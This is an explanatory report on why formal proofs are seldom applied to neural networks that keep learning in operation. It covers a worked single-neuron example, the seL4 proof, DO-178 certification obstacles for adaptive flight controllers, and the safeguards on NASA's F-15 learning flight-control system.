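# Why theorem proving has seldom been applied to neural networks that adapt in operation, and what is used instead

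## What a software proof needs and what changes when the program learns

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets its requirements for every input it could receive, including untested ones. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always finishes and produces the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that proofs of programs still follow Turing's pattern of proving a small fact about each instruction and then joining the facts into a proof of the whole.

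A year before that proof, Turing had described simple machines that learn, an early form of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. In a *frozen network*, the builders fix those numbers before the network is used. An *adaptive network* keeps changing them during use, as a flight controller might do to compensate for a stuck rudder. Researchers have proved many facts about frozen networks, but they have seldom tried theorem proving, the most laborious kind of formal verification, on adaptive ones. Nine cases help explain why, and what engineers, researchers and regulators use instead: a flight-software standard, a NASA F-15 with a learning network in its controls, machine-checked proofs about learning algorithms, collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, certified ranges of weights, stability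 theorems, proved monitors, regulators' rules for models that change, and programs that rewrite themselves.

### One neuron and its learning rule

A neural network is made of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The multipliers and constants are the network's *weights*. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave as differently as two unrelated programs.

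A single neuron is enough to show the difficulty. Give it one input x, a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and one weight w, with no constant:

y = max(0, w·x)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1, perhaps because y sets a valve that a larger command would damage.

In a real network a learning rule sets the weights. The usual rule is gradient descent. It scores the error on an example with a formula called the loss, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that the right output for input x is t, and that the loss is the squared error (w·x − t)². As long as w and x are positive, the rule is

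new w = w − η · 2x(w·x − t)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Start at w = 0.8 with η = 0.75, and let the neuron learn from an example with x = 1 and t = 1. The error w·x − t is −0.2, so the weight rises by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, to 1.1. The same example again brings it down to 0.95, then up to 1.025, and the weight closes in on 1 in ever smaller swings.

In a frozen network this rule stops running before release. In an adaptive network it keeps running.

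### Theorem proving, model checking and solvers

*Formal methods* are techniques that use mathematics to establish properties of systems. All of them need a *specification*, a precise, checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. Here the specification is that y ≤ 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1.

*Theorem proving* means writing a system and its specification as mathematical statements, then deriving the specification by logical steps. Usually a person guides the proof and a computer program checks each step. With w = 0.8 the proof takes one line: x is at most 1, so 0.8·x is at most 0.8, and the larger of 0 and 0.8·x is therefore below 1. The proof does not depend on how many values x can take, which is the great strength of the technique.

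In *model checking*, a tool automatically explores every state that a finite or simplified model of the system can reach. If a run violates the specification, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. There are infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1, so a model checker needs a coarser model of the neuron. If the sensor reports one of 256 levels, the tool can compute all 256 outputs and find that the largest is 0.8. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review of such work, favors model checking over theorem proving because most theorem provers require human time and expertise, while a model checker runs by itself and its counterexamples help fix the fault.

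To check a requirement with an automated solver, the user describes a violation as a set of constraints and asks whether any values satisfy them. For example, if the requirement is that y never exceeds 1, the user asks for an x between 0 and 1 for which y = max(0, 0.8·x) and y > 1. If the solver establishes that no such x exists, the requirement holds. If 0.8 is changed to 1.1, the solver will find a counterexample, such as x = 0.95, which gives y = 1.045. Some *network verifiers*, the automated tools that prove properties of frozen networks, use solvers of this kind.

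Engineers can use several of these techniques on one system. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. Abstract interpretation computes with whole sets of values at once, such as all numbers from 0 to 1, but loses some precision by doing so.

### What every proof needs

The techniques start from the same three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. A verifier takes all three and returns yes or no. A proof also needs a system that stays fixed and enough human effort or computing time to finish. For the neuron, the system is the formula with w = 0.8, the environment is a sensor whose reading stays between 0 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 1.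 The proof takes a minute by hand.

The proof of the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is a full-scale example of the same needs. The object was 8,700 lines of C code, and the specification was an abstract description of everything the kernel should do. For the surroundings, the team modelled user programs as free to do anything, including act maliciously, and assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. The paper *seL4* reports that the 200,000 lines of proof script took about 20 person-years, about nine of which went into tools and libraries. AI agents that write code and proofs together have since cut this kind of labour sharply, so the figure is a poor guide to the effort such a proof would take today.

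According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Users and developers did find small defects in every class of component that the proof had assumed to be correct: hardware, compiler and start-up code.

The first difficulty with neural networks is the specification. Correct behaviour can be described exactly for a kernel, but nobody can write such a description for "recognise a cat". Albarghouthi calls full functional correctness an unrealistic aim for such tasks and turns to partial properties: robustness (small changes to an input should not change the answer), safety (the system should not enter a bad state) and consistency (its answers should not contradict one another or known facts). The requirement y ≤ 1 is also partial, since a neuron with w = 0 meets it but is useless.

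The environment is also harder to specify. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E the system M has property P. For a learned model she replaces E with D, the data, which includes data that nobody has yet seen. The property need not hold for every conceivable stream of data, so someone has to specify which streams it must cover, and Wing asks how anyone could trust that specification. The neuron has the same problem on a small scale. If the sensor drifts and reports 1.3, the output is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, which damages the valve even though the proof is still valid. In an adaptive network, inputs also change the weights that will process later inputs.

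### When the weights move

The remaining condition for a proof is that the program stays fixed, and learning violates it. After the update to w = 1.1, the neuron no longer meets the requirement, because an input of 1 now gives an output of 1.1. The proof for w = 0.8 is still correct, but it applies to a neuron that is no longer in use.

In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, NASA engineers Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) distinguished pre-trained networks, which do not change in operation, from online-learning networks, which do. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones. They listed many checks for pre-trained networks, including confirming that the weights do not change when engineers load them into the aircraft's system. Because the weights are fixed,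 engineers can compute the expected output within a known margin of error. They described one type of online-learning network and left a full treatment to research then under way.

A network can learn in operation with or without a "teacher", meaning correct answers to compare its outputs against, although their definitions also tie learning in operation to learning without one. The neuron above has a teacher, the target t, and could keep learning in operation. A proof depends on whether the weights change after release, and the words "frozen" and "adaptive" refer only to that.

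Proofs about ordinary software also have to be updated when the software changes. The seL4 team found that the effort depended far more on what a change affected than on its size. One new system call took a day to design and implement and less than a person-week to verify. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but broke conditions that much of the proof relied on, and reverification took about a person-year. Programmers made those changes and knew what they had altered, whereas a learning rule can change every weight at every step, with nobody there to identify which parts of the old proof still hold.

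The same difficulty affects evidence much weaker than proof. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on language models that update their own weights, argues that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification". Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights.

When a network learns, the code of the neuron and the learning rule stays the same and only a stored number changes, which also happens all the time in verified programs. The seL4 proof handles such changes with some 80 *invariants*, conditions that, once true, stay true at every later step; one is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. A proof about an adaptive network would likewise have to treat the network and its learning rule together as the fixed object, with a specification that holds for every weight the rule can reach. Seshia and colleagues describe the options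 in similar terms, as either accounting for future changes at design time or verifying repeatedly as the system evolves.

### One setting, a range, or every course of learning

People can mean three quite different things when they call a learning network "verified".

They may mean a claim about a single setting of the weights, such as "With w = 0.8, y never exceeds 1." This claim is true, but it doesn't cover any other weight, not even 0.81.

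A claim about a program that learns may cover a range of weights. For example, the product w·x is at most 1 for every weight w from 0 to 1 and every input x from 0 to 1. The proof takes one line and remains valid after any update that keeps w in that range. If w moves from 0.8 to 0.95, it is enough to check that the new value is between 0 and 1. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses the term "locally invariant domain" for this kind of region in a full-sized network.

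A weight outside a certified range may still be safe. For the neuron, 1 is the exact limit, but in larger networks the tools usually work with bounds that are wider than the true range. Albarghouthi gives the example of adding a number between 0 and 1 to its own negative. The answer is always 0, but arithmetic on ranges treats the two terms as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this accumulate from layer to layer, so a tool may fail to certify many settings that are harmless.

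The strongest claim covers every course that learning can take: from any permitted start, whatever examples arrive and in whatever order, the weight never leaves the safe range. The range proof does not establish this, because it does not cover how the learning rule changes the weight. In the run from 0.8 to 1.1, 0.95 and 1.025, the weight converges on 1, which is a safe value, but breaks the requirement at every other step along the way. A theorem that learning eventually converges would therefore be true of this neuron but would not protect the valve.

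With two further assumptions, though, the claim has a short proof. Let the learning rate be at most 0.5, and let every target t lie between 0 and x. For any positive x the learning rule can then be rearranged as

new w = (1 − a)·w + a·(t/x), with a = 2ηx²

Since x is at most 1 and η is at most 0.5, a lies between 0 and 1. The ratio t/x also lies between 0 and 1. The new weight is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it lies in the same range. When x = 0, the weight does not change. The condition 0 ≤ w ≤ 1 is therefore an invariant of learning, and y ≤ 1 holds at every step.

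Both assumptions are necessary to the argument. A learning rate of 0.75 took the weight to 1.1. With the permitted rate of 0.5, a single example with x = 0.5 and t = 1 does the same, since its ratio t/x is 2. An engineer can set the learning rate, but the second assumption is much harder to guarantee because it concerns examples that have not arrived yet.

One solution is to correct the weight after each update. Values above 1 become 1 and values below 0 become 0, so the range proof covers all of learning, whatever the data. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does this for networks that learn by trial and error, with a certified region in place of the interval from 0 to 1. Another solution is to define the weight so that it cannot leave the range. If the rule adjusts another number v, and the neuron uses w = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), then w lies between 0 and 1 for every v. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law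 Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a result of this type for a special kind of network layer, showing that monotonicity holds at every step of training under any learning rule, loss or dataset. A third approach, in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), is to compute bounds on all the weights that training could reach when the data may vary within stated limits. Computing the exact set is intractable for large models, so the bounds have to be loose.

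If the correct response to a damaged valve requires w = 1.2, the clipped neuron will never learn that response, however many examples it receives.

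## Why a flight-software standard does not fit a controller that learns

Aircraft have the same problem as the damaged valve. If a rudder jams or part of a wing breaks off, the controller's usual settings may no longer keep the aircraft under control, so engineers have designed flight controllers that learn new settings within seconds. The military has used adaptive controllers, for example in guided bombs, but civil aviation has been reluctant to. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explained that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified no such controller because nobody had settled how to verify one. Ten years later, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) listed largely the same certification gaps, and there was still no certified example.

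Some certified aircraft carry controllers whose settings change in flight. In *gain scheduling*, engineers work out a table of gains (the numbers by which a controller multiplies an error), and the flight computer picks the row that matches the current speed and altitude. Every row is fixed, so engineers can test each one before release. Jacklin points out that no table can cover damage, because an aircraft can break in countless ways.

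### What DO-178 requires

The main obstacle to certification is DO-178, a standard for airborne software from RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. A developer may propose another way to show that software is safe, but nobody has defined one, so according to Jacklin people generally treat DO-178 as compulsory. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

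DO-178 lists objectives and leaves the design of the software to the developer. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, count 43 objectives for verification alone.

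Developers break the requirements for the whole system down into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They must also maintain traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing code back to requirements exposes functions that nobody requested.

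Engineers also write the tests from the requirements. According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), they confirm that the tests cover every requirement, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing requirement or an unwanted function. For the most critical software, engineers measure modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *EQ-Robin* (2025) explains that the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and its speed is below a limit. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

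Coverage measures like this reveal very little about a neural network. Two tests of the neuron y = max(0, w·x), one where w·x is positive and one where it is negative, exercise all its code and both outcomes of its only decision. This is true whether w is 0.8, which protects the valve, or 1.1, which does not. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input exercised all the code of a network. They also consider traceability unachievable, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

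Even frozen networks fit the standard badly, although Dmitriev and colleagues found a route to approval at Level D, the second lowest, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which aims at the stricter Level C, reports no relevant coverage measure for its network. Dmitriev and colleagues excluded networks that learn in operation because these add "another layer of substantial complexity".

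### The six items that adaptation makes harder

Jacklin condensed DO-178B into 25 items and marked whether each was harder for adaptive software. He marked 19 of them "No", including the source code, the quality records and the assessment of possible failures, although he noted that the last becomes more complex. The six that he marked "Yes" are:

- defining the performance requirements
- defining the software requirements and everything derived from them
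- planning the verification
- writing the test cases and procedures
- writing the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the developer sets out how it will comply
- collecting life-cycle data, the records of how the team developed and tested the software

The first problem is setting the requirements. For an ordinary controller, engineers can require a certain gain margin (how far the gain can rise before the aircraft becomes unstable) and phase margin (how much lag the control loop can tolerate). An adaptive controller changes its own gains, so a margin measured at one moment may not hold at the next. NASA defined some replacement measures in 2009, but Nguyen wrote in 2018 that they still needed validation in simulations and flight tests.

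An adaptive controller also conflicts with DO-178B in principle. Rushby (2008) observes in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that the standard calls for complete requirements and for software that does only what they specify. The designers of an adaptive controller deliberately leave part of its behaviour for it to learn in flight. They can reduce the conflict by giving the controller a narrower job. Jacklin mentions an ordinary autopilot with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll. Engineers can test whether a controller levels the wings from up to 75 degrees, but not whether it can recover from every kind of damage.

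Without precise requirements, a developer cannot write tests with a clear pass mark, and the verification plan is weaker too. DO-178B also calls for developers to define the tests before anyone writes code. Control engineers, however, usually try changes in simulation until something works, and seldom record what failed. Jacklin finds this habit in non-adaptive projects too, but thinks it does more damage in adaptive ones because they are more complex.

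### Why engineers cannot simply check the weights

Jacklin argues that a learning controller may have no correct set of weights, or too many, so it may not be possible to test the controller by checking whether it arrives at the correct ones.

His example is a neuron with six inputs. To determine its six weights, engineers need the right output for at least six linearly independent input patterns, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. They cannot get six such patterns if two of the sensors always agree. Suppose two accelerometers on a wing always give the same reading x, so they contribute w₁x + w₂x to the output. If the right contribution is x, then any two weights that add up to 1 are correct, such as 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 10 and −9. All three pairs pass every test in which the sensors agree. But if the first sensor reads 1 and the second drifts to 0.9, the pairs contribute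 0.95, 1 and 1.9.

In other cases no correct weights exist. If the right contribution is 1 for a shared reading of 1, but 0.9 for a shared reading of 0.5, the two weights would have to add up to both 1 and 1.8.

Having several solutions also interferes with redundancy, a common safeguard. DO-178B advises it for safety-critical software, preferably in the form of two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods. Two learning controllers could reach the same result in different ways, so a disagreement between them before they reach it would not prove that either had failed.

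Sensor noise can make a controller replace good weights with worse ones. When control is good, the commands hardly change, so the controller has little to learn from. Suppose an aircraft responds with 2 units of motion for each unit a control surface moves. If the surface moves by 0.001 and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.01, the measured motion lies anywhere from −0.008 to 0.012. A controller that divides this motion by the surface movement could estimate the response as anything from −8 to 12. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to the commands, which improves learning but makes control less steady, or they can stop the learning when errors are small. Jacklin considers both remedies easy to evaluate in simulation but hard to verify by analysis.

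What the network learns also depends on its starting weights. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, explain that gradient descent may stop at the nearest low point of the error curve, even if there is a lower one further along. Using the same starting weights each time would make the result repeatable, but the controller may have to start in flight, after a reboot or when the pilot switches it on.

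The lack of a unique set of weights is a weaker objection than noise, because safety requirements usually concern behaviour, and different weights can produce safe behaviour. The neuron that drives the valve, for example, was safe with any weight from 0 to 1. Jacklin also acknowledges that engineers usually do evaluate the learning algorithm and the controller as one unit. Noise is more serious because it can spoil a controller that has already passed its tests.

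### Tests without a known answer

A test needs an input and an expected output, but engineers may not know what output to expect from an adaptive controller. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA by researchers at Honeywell and NASA. Their example is a flight controller that uses newly learned values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a failure. These values can be any real numbers within a range, so there are infinitely many possible settings. The researchers conclude that no review, test or conventional analysis can show that the controller meets its requirements for all of them. They add that engineers cannot observe the state the controller has reached through learning, and so cannot work out the correct output for a test. Even the single neuron gave a different output for the same input after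 each update.

Engineers can test ordinary software even when an input, such as an airspeed reading, can take infinitely many values. They use the requirements to divide the values into *equivalence classes*, ranges that the program should treat alike, and test a few values from each. Learned weights can also take infinitely many values, but engineers can't test them this way because nobody knows where the boundaries between their classes are.

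Engineers can read the learned weights from the computer's memory in a laboratory, so it is also too strong to call the learned state unobservable. An appendix to the study describes the example controller as deterministic once its full starting state, including the learned values, is known. However, engineers cannot know before release which weights a future flight will produce.

Testers also cannot try every combination of parameter values. Jacklin considers running simulations that cover all combinations of a few values for each parameter. Three parameters with five values each require 5³ = 125 runs. (His paper gives the number as 243, which is 3⁵.) Ten parameters would require about 9.8 million runs, and twenty would require about 95 trillion, or three million years at one run per second. Jacklin and colleagues note that the networks in modern control systems typically have dozens of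 parameters. Even if every run were completed, the values between the chosen points would remain untested.

Random sampling avoids this explosion because the number of runs does not depend on the number of parameters. But Jacklin reports that certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion for a system without a backup. To establish such a rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion random runs without a failure, and the result would hold only for the simulated aircraft and the assumed mix of conditions. NASA's RASCLE tool instead searches in the direction in which stability falls fastest. It may find an unsafe case in few runs, but Nguyen points out that simulations can never prove that no problems remain.

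### Can adaptive software satisfy the standard as it is?

Some developers thought that a flight-software standard could fit a controller that learns. Jacklin cites Santhanam, who spoke at a NASA and FAA software conference in 2005, for the view that existing methods for ordinary software can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin and colleagues credit Santhanam with the supporting observation that adaptive software always behaves the same way given the same inputs and starting conditions.

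Jacklin replied that a developer could write all the documents, but that DO-178B provides no measure of whether they are adequate. That judgement falls to the FAA and to a designated engineering representative, who works out the certification process with the agency. Neither had an earlier adaptive system for comparison.

Santhanam was right about determinism, which makes tests repeatable. But each test covers only one history of learning, and an aircraft never meets the same turbulence twice. A team could verify to Level A both the code that applies the weights and the code that updates them, and still not know how the aircraft would handle after an hour in a storm.

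Wilkinson and colleagues took a position between the two. They judged DO-178B inadequate but thought that DO-178C and its supplements could work without major changes to the regulations. One supplement covers formal methods, which they consider necessary because there are too many learned states to test. Engineers would first have to specify mathematically what the whole system must do to be safe. The researchers proposed five safety objectives with their example controller in mind and suggested ways to meet them.

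| Safety objective | Some of the suggested means |
|---|---|
| Learning is stable and converges, as shown during development | Stability proofs with explicit assumptions and limits |
| Learning remains stable and convergent in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors that trigger a recovery |
| The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Switching based on the health of the aircraft |
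| Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt | A gradual change from one controller to the other |
| It does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution | No learning from signals too small to be informative |

Limiting the learned values is the same idea as clipping the neuron's weight. The stability proofs are the weak point because they depend on a model of the aircraft. Jacklin adds that such a proof cannot guarantee how fast the controller learns, and whether a damaged aircraft survives may depend on a few seconds.

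The researchers also went through DO-178 objective by objective, but ran out of resources before finishing. Like Jacklin, they found that many objectives are probably no harder to meet for adaptive software. They disagreed with him about traceability, which he had marked as no harder, because they thought it was difficult to show that the requirements account for everything the controller might learn to do.

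### Two missing techniques

Wilkinson and colleagues say their approach would also need two techniques to keep the work manageable, neither of which was known. One would sort the learned states into a few equivalence classes, so that engineers could check each class instead of every state. The other would measure how much of the range of learned states the engineers had covered, as MC/DC does for code.

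A proof that covers every permitted weight at once, like the one for the neuron, needs neither technique. They matter when engineers have no such proof and must combine partial proofs with tests and simulations, as they probably would for a whole aircraft.

A decade later, neither technique seems to exist in the form the study called for. Researchers have proposed many coverage measures for neural networks, but these concern the inputs or the activity of the neurons, with the weights held fixed. The simplest counts how many neurons the tests activate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs were enough to activate every neuron in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neural networks, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this version as a way to establish causal links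 between groups of neurons.

High scores on such measures probably don't mean much. According to *NPC* (2022), studies have found no correlation between structural coverage and the detection of defects in networks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that one leading proposal does not qualify as a coverage criterion. The proposal's values have no upper bound, so testers could never reach 100%. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) offers a measure of completeness, but it applies to a grid of operating conditions. The paper treats coverage as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

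Work on equivalence classes has a similar limitation. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) groups situations that a network seems to treat alike. The equivalence is only "believed" because it rests on the tests available so far.

The closest substitute is a certified range of weights, which acts as an equivalence class for only one requirement, so a different requirement needs a new certificate.

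*Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) formally verifies a method that adjusts a controller until the aircraft responds like a reference model. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates, which are formulas with some numbers left blank. A solver searched for numbers that would make the guarantees follow from the assumptions in every case. Researchers can therefore prove theorems about adaptive flight control, but the guarantees hold only while the aircraft satisfies the assumptions.

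### Five reasons why proofs are rare

The most basic reason is that engineers have not agreed on what counts as success for a controller that learns, so there is nothing definite to prove. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) note in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* that civil certification assumes engineers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Nguyen lists gusts, structural limits, bad sensor data, delays and the pilot's reactions among the things a complete set of requirements would have to cover.

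The changing object is the reason peculiar to learning. Mathematics can deal with it in principle, as clipping the weight did for the neuron.

The uncertain plant is harder to deal with. The plant is what the controller steers, in this case the aircraft, and a proof about the aircraft's behaviour needs a model of the aircraft. Damage makes that model wrong just when adaptation is most useful. Making the controller learn faster does not solve the problem. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) warns that aggressive learning can drive the control surfaces to their limits and set off motions that the model leaves out.

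Making proofs cheaper to write would remove only part of the expense. Engineers also have to build a realistic simulation, show that it matches the aircraft, and find suitable tools, some of which did not exist when Wilkinson and colleagues wrote.

Unfamiliarity with proofs and formal methods hinders both developers and certification officials. Jacklin observed that most engineers do not easily understand stability proofs, and that a proof only specialists can follow may not convince the officials who must approve the aircraft. Eight years later, Wilkinson and colleagues found that formal methods had still not spread widely among developers, and they recommended user guides and a trial on a real adaptive system.

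## NASA's F-15 with a learning neural network in the control loop

In 2006, two test pilots evaluated a modified NASA F-15 fighter whose control system included a neural network with weights that kept changing in flight. Civil regulators had not certified any controller that learns, and nobody had proved that this aircraft would meet its requirements with the network switched on. The engineers relied instead on limits around the network, a conventional controller that could take over, and a test programme that began with mild failures.

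The Intelligent Flight Control System project produced two designs. In the first, the learning neural network updated a description of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In the second, the network corrected the control commands directly.

### Learning the aerodynamics

The controller in the first design needed 26 numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly the nose pitches when a tail surface moves. Engineers usually store such numbers in large tables. To save memory, the F-15 engineers trained a neural network to reproduce the tables and then fixed its weights.

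The frozen network could not account for damage, so the design added a program that estimated the numbers from sensor readings and a second network that learned the corrections. The second network, a Dynamic Cell Structure, divided flight conditions into regions and represented each by a point called a node. For any input, it found the nearest node and returned the value stored there. Learning moved and added nodes, and strengthened or weakened the links between them. The network could then supply the same correction when the aircraft returned to similar conditions.

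Engineers had mistakenly trained the frozen network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They noticed the error only after test flights in 1999, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that when the project resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether learning would correct it.

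In the summer of 2003 the aircraft carried the learning network, but the network's corrections went only to a recorder and the control room, not to the controller. During two automated manoeuvres, the program estimated corrections of 0.0025 and then 0.0024 to the pitching effect of angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), both more than half the stored value. Another correction was 0.0017 the first time and 0.0030 the second, so not every estimate was repeatable. When Williams put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted handling improved from the middle of three grades to the best.

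Flying a network this way is very safe, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that once the network's output reaches the controls, it changes how the aircraft flies, which in turn changes the network's weights.

### The 2002 verification guide

Mackall and colleagues wrote their verification guide with this project in mind. Most of its checks concern the frozen network:

- **Training data.** The examples should cover all the conditions the network will meet. For an error of 1%, there should be about 100 times as many examples as weights.
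- **Test data.** Engineers should test the network on examples that it has not seen. In the guide's sample, the training data include sideslip angles of 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, and the test data use the midpoints, 3.5 and 6.25.
- **Sensitivity.** Engineers should change an input slightly and measure how far the output moves. A sudden jump may reveal a fault that a low average error conceals.
- **Scaling.** If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error can round to zero, and the network will look perfectly trained when it is not.
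- **Stopping.** Training should end at a stated error, after a stated number of steps, or when further steps bring almost no improvement.

These checks would probably not have caught the nozzle mistake, because a network that accurately reproduces the wrong tables will pass any test drawn from those tables. Engineers could find the error only by comparing the tables with the real aircraft.

For a network that learns in flight, the guide recommends confirming that any stability proof suits the learning rule. The project planned to use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease shows that a system settles. For the Dynamic Cell Structure, the only type of learning network it covers, the guide also recommends comparing versions of the software, inspecting graphs of the output, and checking the whole boundary of the data instead of only its corners and midpoints. The network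 that later controlled the aircraft was of a different type.

### Correcting the controls directly

The second design was "direct adaptive". *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* explains that such a controller reduces the error between the desired and actual response without identifying its cause, which could be a jammed tail surface or a broken wing tip.

The controller first converted the pilot's stick movement into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would give. It then used a simplified model of the F-15 to calculate which control surfaces to move, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added further corrections. Each network was a weighted sum of its inputs, scarcely more complicated than the single neuron that drove the valve. The learning rule changed each weight 80 times a second:

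change in W = −G · (U·B + L·|U|·W) · dt

Here W is the weight, B its input, U the error signal, G the speed of learning and dt the time step of 0.0125 seconds. The first term in the brackets moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The second, with strength L, pulls the weight back towards zero so that it does not keep growing.

Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. However, Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory does not give the size of the bound. The proof therefore cannot establish that the system meets the pilots' safety requirement, which was that if the network disengaged, the jolt must not exceed 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, measured from steady flight.

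### Limits and disengagement

The learning software ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers planned for the possibility that it would fail. The worst failure they considered was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a large movement of a control surface and keeps commanding it.

The engineers first restricted the network's learning. Each weight had upper and lower limits, like the clipped weight of the neuron. The learning rule also ignored errors inside a *dead zone*, so that the network would not keep adapting to small ones. The engineers set the dead zone's width at 120% of the errors they saw when flying an undamaged aircraft fairly aggressively in simulation.

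A monitor in the main flight computers then checked quantities such as speed, altitude, angle of attack and acceleration. If any went outside its permitted range, the aircraft reverted to its conventional controller. This protection was too slow for a hardover. In a simulated pitch-up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the monitor's limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network. The engineers judged that response unacceptable too.

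They therefore added a "floating limiter", which acted on the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond:

1. Inside a moving window, commands could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow.
2. The window drifted slowly towards the current command, which let the network build up a large correction gradually.
3. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it to the window's own speed, started a timer and told the network to stop learning.
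4. If the command stayed at the edge for more than 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverted to conventional control. Crossing a fixed outer limit had the same effect at once.

With the limiter, the simulated pitch-up peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, the limiter cut the peak from 11 g to 2.5 g and kept the load on the forward fuselage well below 80% of the design limit. Without the limiter, the load would have been more than twice the limit.

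The engineers tested the limiter by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not test hardovers at the times in between.

Structural loads needed separate protection because unusual combinations of control surfaces could overstress one part of the aircraft. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that a model of these loads was too large for the flight computer's memory. The team ran it on the ground and flew only manoeuvres for which it predicted loads within 70% of the design limit. In flight, loads on the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, occasionally reached 84% of the limit.

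The pilot and the control room provided the last layer of protection. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took as many as 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and confirmed each selection. The pilot had three ways to disengage. In formation flight, the F-15 flew further than usual from the other aircraft in case the network disengaged unexpectedly.

### The Confidence Tool

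NASA's Ames Research Center also developed the Confidence Tool, which estimates during operation how far the network's output can be trusted. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes its result as an error bar around the output.

The tool uses Bayesian probability, which represents an uncertain quantity as a range of values, some more likely than others. Suppose the neuron's weight is 0.8, give or take 0.01. For an input of 1, the output then lies between 0.79 and 0.81. If the uncertainty is 0.3, the output could be anything from 0.5 to 1.1, which includes values that would damage the valve. The average output is 0.8 in both cases, but only the first output deserves much trust.

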